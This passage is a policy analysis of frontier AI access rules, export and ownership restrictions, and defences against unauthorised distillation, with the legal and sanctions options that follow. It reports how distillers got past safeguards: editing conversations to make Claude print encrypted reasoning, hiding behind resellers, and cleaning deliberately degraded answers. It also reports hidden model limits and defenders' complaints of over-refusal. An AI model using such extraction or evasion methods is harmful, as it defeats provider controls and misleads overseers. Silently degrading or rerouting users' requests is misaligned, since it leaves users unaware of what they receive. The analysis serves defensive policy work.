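Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, includes about 100 well-known technology companies and institutions. At the end of June, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when partners outside the United States could regain access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block more than dangerous requests. They also stop ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that might be for defence, and some that are probably harmless. This margin means a jailbreak has to get further before it reaches anything dangerous, but it also means a small company without access to Mythos 5 can't easily use Fable 5 to check its own software for flaws. Fable 5 also limited some work on building AI models. At first it switched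 those requests to a weaker model without telling the user, but Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible after researchers complained (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for cyber defenders, in February 2026. Customers who prove their identity get a more permissive model, and the most permissive one is available only by invitation. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, many of whom had complained that frontier models refused too much of their work (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

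GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has tighter limits. The general version can review code for security but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give advanced cyber functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them to Fortune (2026). Although OpenAI has a safety reason to keep the group small, it also has a commercial reason to widen it, because it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue.

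Each added customer creates another way for access to leak, through a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an undisclosed foreign tie. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each customer has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others. For n customers,

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With 100 customers, the chance of at least one leak of access is about 10 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. Such a leak is much less serious than a theft of weights, because the provider can close the account once it notices. Still, a programme large enough to include most hospitals and water companies is likely to have some leaks, so it needs monitoring as well as vetting.

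Access rules also require someone to choose the customers. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies allowed to use Mythos 5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Semafor reported that US officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telephone company. If officials won't explain such a judgement, an allied company can't correct a mistake or remove the cause of concern.

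### Country rules and the Singapore route

The large providers have different rules for Chinese customers. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal, as The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains.

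| Provider | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|
| Google | Sells in Singapore and Hong Kong, and forbids distillation |
| OpenAI | Blocks China and Hong Kong, and serves some Chinese-owned companies where it can enforce its safeguards |
| Anthropic | Bars Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate |

OpenAI told the Financial Times that nationality alone shouldn't decide access. It judges customers partly by what they do, and in June it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Google admitted that geographical limits do little to stop a determined user.

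Anthropic says in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that it refuses any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell. On paper, this stops Chinese companies from getting access through Singapore subsidiaries. But according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the Chinese payments company Ant gave its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. Other companies got access through cloud providers. Anthropic responded by tightening its rules again.

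An ownership rule works best against companies that use their own names. It would stop an Alibaba subsidiary from signing a contract, but not the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, because people who open fraudulent accounts don't disclose who owns the company behind them. The rule also hurts law-abiding customers, because a Singapore company with a Chinese parent loses access to Claude even if it only wants help with bookkeeping.

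The Atlantic Council compares access rules with controls on spyware, which dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to add to an existing arrangement on arms and sensitive technology. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The Atlantic Council's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 found that companies set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape export controls. The Israeli company QuaDream used one to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council therefore wants regulators to look at the whole market. It recommends disclosing the real owners of AI resellers and corporate customers, tracking company officers who reappear under new names, screening investment in offensive AI abroad, and bringing allies into the system.

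The comparison fits resellers and subsidiaries well, except that in the spyware cases the seller moved to escape controls, whereas here the buyer moves and the seller stays in the United States. OpenAI can still see a Singapore customer's requests and cut the customer off, as it did with the users linked to Alibaba. A provider's servers are a physical chokepoint as long as nobody else has the weights, which partly answers the objection in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where such chokepoints exist. However, the provider can't easily see who is behind an account.

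BIS's November rule already applies an ownership test to rented chips, but in July no similar rule prevented a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary from buying access to a model. Applying the same test to both would be more consistent, but it would need identity checks strong enough to catch customers who lie.

### Three aims that pull apart

Access rules have to serve three aims: preventing direct misuse, preventing copying, and keeping the model available to allies and defenders. A hacker may need only a few hundred answers, many of them dangerous. Copying a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, takes thousands or millions of them, and nearly all can look harmless. A defender looking for flaws needs some of the same answers as the hacker.

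Filters on dangerous subjects therefore do little to prevent the copying of general coding skill, and request limits do little against hacking. Even against copying, per-account limits don't work well. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, and a coding tool can send that many for a single task.

| Design | Direct misuse | Copying | Allies and defenders |
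|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for all foreigners | Blocks foreign users of the named models | Leaves older models open | Cuts off nearly everyone |
| Block by location | Easy to get around | Easy to get around | Keeps most allies supplied |
| Ownership rule | Stops openly Chinese-owned customers | Misses false accounts and resellers | Keeps most allies supplied |
| General release with filters | Good while the filters hold | Protects dangerous subjects, not general skills | Blocks much defensive work |
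| Vetted access to the full model | Good if vetting works | Good for the full version | Helps those on the list |

Combining filters for the public with full access for vetted defenders is the best of these designs for preventing misuse. It denies the most dangerous functions to a foreign intelligence service using ordinary accounts, while giving them to at least some defenders. An ownership rule adds a little protection and has modest drawbacks. The combination is weak against copying, because users can still collect millions of good answers about ordinary software from the public version. It also denies full access to most small defenders and many allies.

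The June order did worst on the third aim, and its protection against misuse also meant withdrawing a product from the public. A future order could name particular military or intelligence customers, or suspend only the function that causes concern. Anthropic could have complied with a suspension of one function without checking anyone's nationality. Anthropic wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. That would favour companies that can afford the testing, including Anthropic, but it would also give customers some warning.

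### When anyone can download a comparable model

Even a restriction that gives defenders useful time loses much of its value once people can download an equally capable model.

One of the four criteria in Anthropic's proposed scale for judging jailbreaks is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available. Regulators could apply the same test to access rules by measuring how far a restricted model would take users beyond those tools. By Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5's lead over Z.ai's best model on ExploitBench shrank from 54 points to 24 in about two months, and Z.ai has since published that model's weights. Android Central gives Astra's score as 100 percent, so withholding Astra's exploit functions still denies attackers some capability. These scores come from different testers and measure only one part of an attack, but they show how quickly a restriction can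 go out of date.

By this test the June order was hard to justify. If Anthropic's results are right, users could have got everything the jailbroken Fable 5 revealed from Kimi K2.7 instead. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether his department had tested them all against one standard.

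Keeping an outdated restriction can also do harm. Users turned away by Fable 5 may run GLM-5.3 on rented chips, where no AI provider can see their requests. Defenders may do the same, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. Someone distilling a model can use an open-weight model as the teacher instead.

Some people want broad access even to the newest models. A critic of Fable 5's limits, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the laboratory with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else should be free to. He said this would keep the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. His proposal would also give attackers the newest hacking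 capabilities before defenders had time to prepare.

The case for wider access is stronger for functions that open-weight models already provide. Providers could review their filters whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and stop blocking work that anyone can now do with it. Small companies and foreign defenders would gain most, because they are the least likely to be on a list of trusted partners. But wider access gives distillers more outputs to collect, and providers would have to recognise them by their behaviour.

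## Detecting, degrading and punishing unauthorised distillation

A provider can keep suspected distillers out, hide the most instructive part of its model's output, or alter the output so that a model trained on it learns badly. All three measures also affect honest customers, and in published experiments copiers found ways around both hidden and altered output. The US government has threatened to punish distillers, but as of mid-October 2026 it hadn't put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation.

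### Checking customers and watching traffic

Country and ownership rules stop a distiller that signs up under its own name. To get past them, Chinese companies use what the NSA, CISA and the FBI call "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide their customers' identities. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A provider could demand identity documents for every account, which would make false accounts more expensive but also put off honest customers who value their privacy.

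Providers can also look for suspicious patterns of use. The agencies advise them to watch for customers who use far more than expected for their subscription, and for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes from public reports that providers probably recognise most campaigns only in hindsight.

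Detection also produces false alarms, which can outnumber correct flags because distillers are rare among customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. If the provider blocked every flagged account, about eleven in twelve of the blocked accounts would belong to honest customers.

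Providers could detect more distillation by sharing information, since distillers spread their requests across several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lets them do this. But according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange. US agencies resolved similar uncertainty about sharing cybersecurity information with a policy statement in 2014, and they could do the same for distillation.

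### Hiding the reasoning

Many providers show a summary of the chain of thought instead of all of it. Honest users lose some insight into how the model reached its answer, and the summary protects the model less than it seems to. Javaheri and colleagues collected summaries and answers from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models, had a weak open model expand them into full reasoning, and trained a small student model on the result. For Claude and GPT, they could compare this student with one trained on the models' real reasoning, and the two did about equally well after reinforcement learning.

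Reinforcement learning makes up the difference because it needs only a few correct attempts to reward, and even rough reasoning from a teacher model can help a student model produce them. These experiments covered only mathematics and student models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Anthropic also encrypts Claude's full reasoning. Software that uses the API sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers had found that editing the earlier conversation could make Claude print the reasoning. In response, Anthropic rejects reasoning that comes back with an altered conversation, as its *Preserved thinking* describes. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse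 it, which makes it harder for distillers to continue old transcripts after Anthropic bans an account.

Measures against distillation also burden honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages or change the available tools during a long task. Their developers must now either adapt them or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

A provider can't hide everything that would help a distiller, because customers need some of it too. Leaving steps out of a proof, for example, would hurt the mathematician who asked for it as well as the distiller. Javaheri and colleagues consider the loss to customers acceptable when a defence covers a single dangerous subject, as Fable 5's cyber filters do.

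### Making answers worse to learn from

Instead of withholding text, a provider can change it. The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each possible next token v, software estimates how much training on that token would harm the stand-in's performance. Call this estimate Δ(v). In its simplest form, the method then picks the teacher's next token with

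altered probability of v ∝ p(v) × e^(λΔ(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's normal probability and λ sets the strength of the alteration. In the coffee-bean riddle, the teacher gave "coffee" a probability of 0.7 and "pencil" 0.2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λΔ is 1 for "pencil" and 0 for everything else. The probability of "pencil" then doubles to 0.40, and that of "coffee" drops to 0.52. The student gets worse lessons, but an honest user is also twice as likely to read "pencil".

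Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The student ended up worse than before distillation, even though the teacher was still 70 percent accurate. Making the teacher's answers more random did the student as much damage only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent. But the altered reasoning would hardly satisfy an honest user who could see it. Given a problem about a painter's sales, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", wrote that it wasn't designed to help with painting charges, and then solved the problem correctly.

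A copier can clean up such text. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues deleted the repetitive passages before training (*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026). This step alone brought the student back above its original level at every defence strength that left the teacher at least 70 percent accurate. They also asked the teacher again when an answer was wrong. Javaheri and colleagues tried reinforcement learning instead.

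| What the copier does | Teacher's loss of accuracy | Student's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as they are | About 20 percent | About 40 percent |
| Cleans the answers and sends twice as many requests | Varies, at the three weakest settings | Almost none |
| Adds reinforcement learning | 10 or 30 percent | Almost none |
| Adds reinforcement learning | 86 percent | Lasting, because the teacher is so bad |

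Doubling the number of requests would raise the cost of the answers in the earlier estimate from $3.6 million to $7.2 million, a small sum for a company that spends over $100 million a year on research computing. But the copier has to know which answers are wrong, so asking again works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check.

Degraded answers force honest customers to ask again too. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 percent loss of accuracy would be too damaging for a provider to accept. Newer methods retrain the teacher model or rewrite its reasoning after it is generated. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also considers how easily a distiller could notice the change. Libon and colleagues point out that researchers have tested nearly all such methods only against copiers who ask each question once and train on whatever answer they get.

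### Worse answers without a warning

NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. To keep the changes subtle, a provider would have to give some customers worse answers without telling them. With the invented false-alarm figures above, eleven in twelve of those customers would be honest. An honest software company might build a faulty answer into its product, whereas if the provider blocked its account, it would at least know to look elsewhere.

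Anthropic has already tried hidden limits. Libon and colleagues describe a leak of source code from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The code showed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions to defend against copying. Fable 5's limits on building AI models were also hidden until researchers complained, although its separate safeguard against distillation was visible from the start.

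In an apology reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic says it hid those limits because users can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore takes longer to make robust. It says a hidden safeguard can also be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a hidden safeguard gives attackers less feedback when they search for a jailbreak. But it also warns that customers can't report mistakes they can't see, and that a provider could widen a hidden safeguard without anyone noticing.

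Secrecy may not work well against the intended target either. The agencies say Chinese companies already use sophisticated tests to detect countermeasures in the answers they collect. One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that someone who had never seen the model at full strength could recognise a weakened version, but in mathematics and programming a distiller can check whether the answers are right, which most small businesses don't do systematically. Openly switching a suspected account to a weaker model also gives the distiller less to learn from, and it doesn't mislead honest customers.

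### A delayed Chinese model

One early sign suggests that the defences are slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

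That comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai is also short of chips. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that it performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai is still improving its models even though GLM-5.5 is late.

### The memorandum, the bill and the blacklist

The White House memorandum that Kratsios signed in April 2026, known as NSTM-4, promises US companies information about distillers, help in coordinating their defences, and best practices. It also commits the administration to "explore a range of measures" against foreign actors, but it imposes no penalties. Lawfare dismissed the memorandum as "governmental fist-shaking". The memorandum acknowledges that copies don't match the performance of the originals, and Axios reports that Kratsios also doubted the copies would keep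 their abilities as detection improves. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would go further. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to IAPS. The full House had apparently not voted on it by July, when the Center for Data Innovation (2026) recommended changes. Supporters may attach it to the annual defence bill.

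The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign organisations that copy US models and the networks that supply them with false accounts. It would then publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of agencies would vote on adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars US companies from shipping goods, software or technology to listed organisations without a licence. The president could also freeze the attackers' property.

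In July the Treasury threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, and the threat drew a warning, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reported in mid-October that no listing over distillation had followed.

The government's treatment of DeepSeek suggests why. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a committee of agencies approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. When the article appeared in June, the government hadn't added anyone to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade. The committee may have had reasons other than distillation, since a US official accused DeepSeek in 2025 of supporting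 China's military and seeking American chips through shell companies.

A listing might also do little to stop copying. BIS has said in published opinions that using software remotely isn't an export, so a listed company wouldn't clearly break export rules by using Claude. Chinese laboratories already need a licence for the best American chips. A listing would mainly make cloud companies and other suppliers more cautious. Freezing a company's property would do more, because it would disrupt payments and hosting. It would also create legal problems for US companies that have built products on that company's open-weight models.

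### Which law a distiller breaks

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Savani and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers it to customers. A provider's most obvious claim is breach of contract, which is hard to enforce against a company in China that used a false name. Copyright doesn't help much either. In the United States it protects only works by human authors, so it is unclear who, if anyone, owns a model's answers. American developers also trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the owners, and they defend this as fair use, which makes it awkward for them to object when others train on their models' answers.

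IAPS suggests treating distillation as theft of trade secrets. A 2022 law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, serious trade secret theft that threatens US security or economic stability. The law also covers those who provide significant support for the theft, which could include account resellers. The government first used it in February 2026. IAPS argues that a model's capabilities, taken together, may count as a trade secret, but admits that this interpretation would be novel. A defendant could argue that the provider sells those capabilities to anyone who opens an account.

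The Center for Data Innovation thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets probably can't stop a campaign with state backing. But it thinks the new bill defines copying too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on companies' terms of service. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in the LessWrong post, forbid using Claude to develop competing products, including to "train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". If the bill relies on such terms, a company could widen the law by rewriting them. A definition based on using false identities and evading blocks would cover most of the conduct that Anthropic has reported without covering everyone who trains a model on another model's answers.

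### Whether punishment would deter anyone

IAPS argues for punishment because the distillers presumably knew they were breaking the rules and carried on because they expected to lose little compared with what they gained. Blocking their accounts hardly changes that, but sanctions might. Just Security adds that optional sanctions give Washington leverage, because it can withhold them if a company stops copying. The bill's public reports would also make the debate less dependent on claims by AI companies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls, but it would do so only if the penalties reduced copying.

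The main argument against punishment is that China could retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths that American manufacturers need, and its commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies over distillation. The long delay over DeepSeek suggests that Washington takes this risk seriously, which makes American threats less credible. Industry groups also object that cloud providers would have to run more checks on their customers. The effect of punishment would also depend on the target, since Moonshot, which plans to sell shares in Hong Kong, has more to fear from financial sanctions than a military laboratory does.

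Harm to open research is a smaller risk, since the bill targets foreign organisations of concern. An American or British university wouldn't face sanctions for an experiment, but a broad legal definition could still make universities and providers more cautious. Javaheri and colleagues had to train student models on answers from commercial models to show that the defences fail. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic approved publication of the team's results. Researchers without contacts at these companies might avoid the subject.

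### Against a state that copies quietly

Most of these measures work best against a company that sends millions of requests and has customers or investors abroad. A state may not be in that position. One experiment improved a strong base model with only 17,000 reasoning examples. Twenty-five accounts could collect that many in a month by each sending 23 requests a day, fewer than the average of 26 from Alibaba's accounts. A state could also buy other people's conversation logs, as SenseTime reportedly did, or use an open-weight model as the teacher.

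| Measure | State that needs little data | State that buys logs | State with an open-weight teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Weak, since a few false accounts are enough | Affect only the seller | No effect |
| Detecting coordinated traffic | Weak, since the traffic looks ordinary | May catch the seller | No effect |
| Hiding the reasoning | Some effect, but summaries still help | Some effect, for the same reason | No effect |
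| Altering answers | Only if the provider suspects the account | Only if the provider suspects the seller | No effect |
| Refusing dangerous subjects | Good while the filters hold | Good, since the logs lack those answers | Only if the teacher lacks the skill |
| Sanctions | Little effect on a ministry | Could deter sellers | No effect once the weights are public |

Refusing to answer questions on dangerous subjects works best against such a state because the model never produces the answers that the state wants to copy or buy. Refusal doesn't stop the state from copying the model's general programming skill, though.

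American providers can't stop a state from using an open-weight teacher that it has already downloaded, and sanctions on the company that published the model can't recall the weights. But if the providers' defences are delaying GLM-5.5, and Z.ai intends to publish its weights, any state counting on that model as its next teacher will also have to wait.
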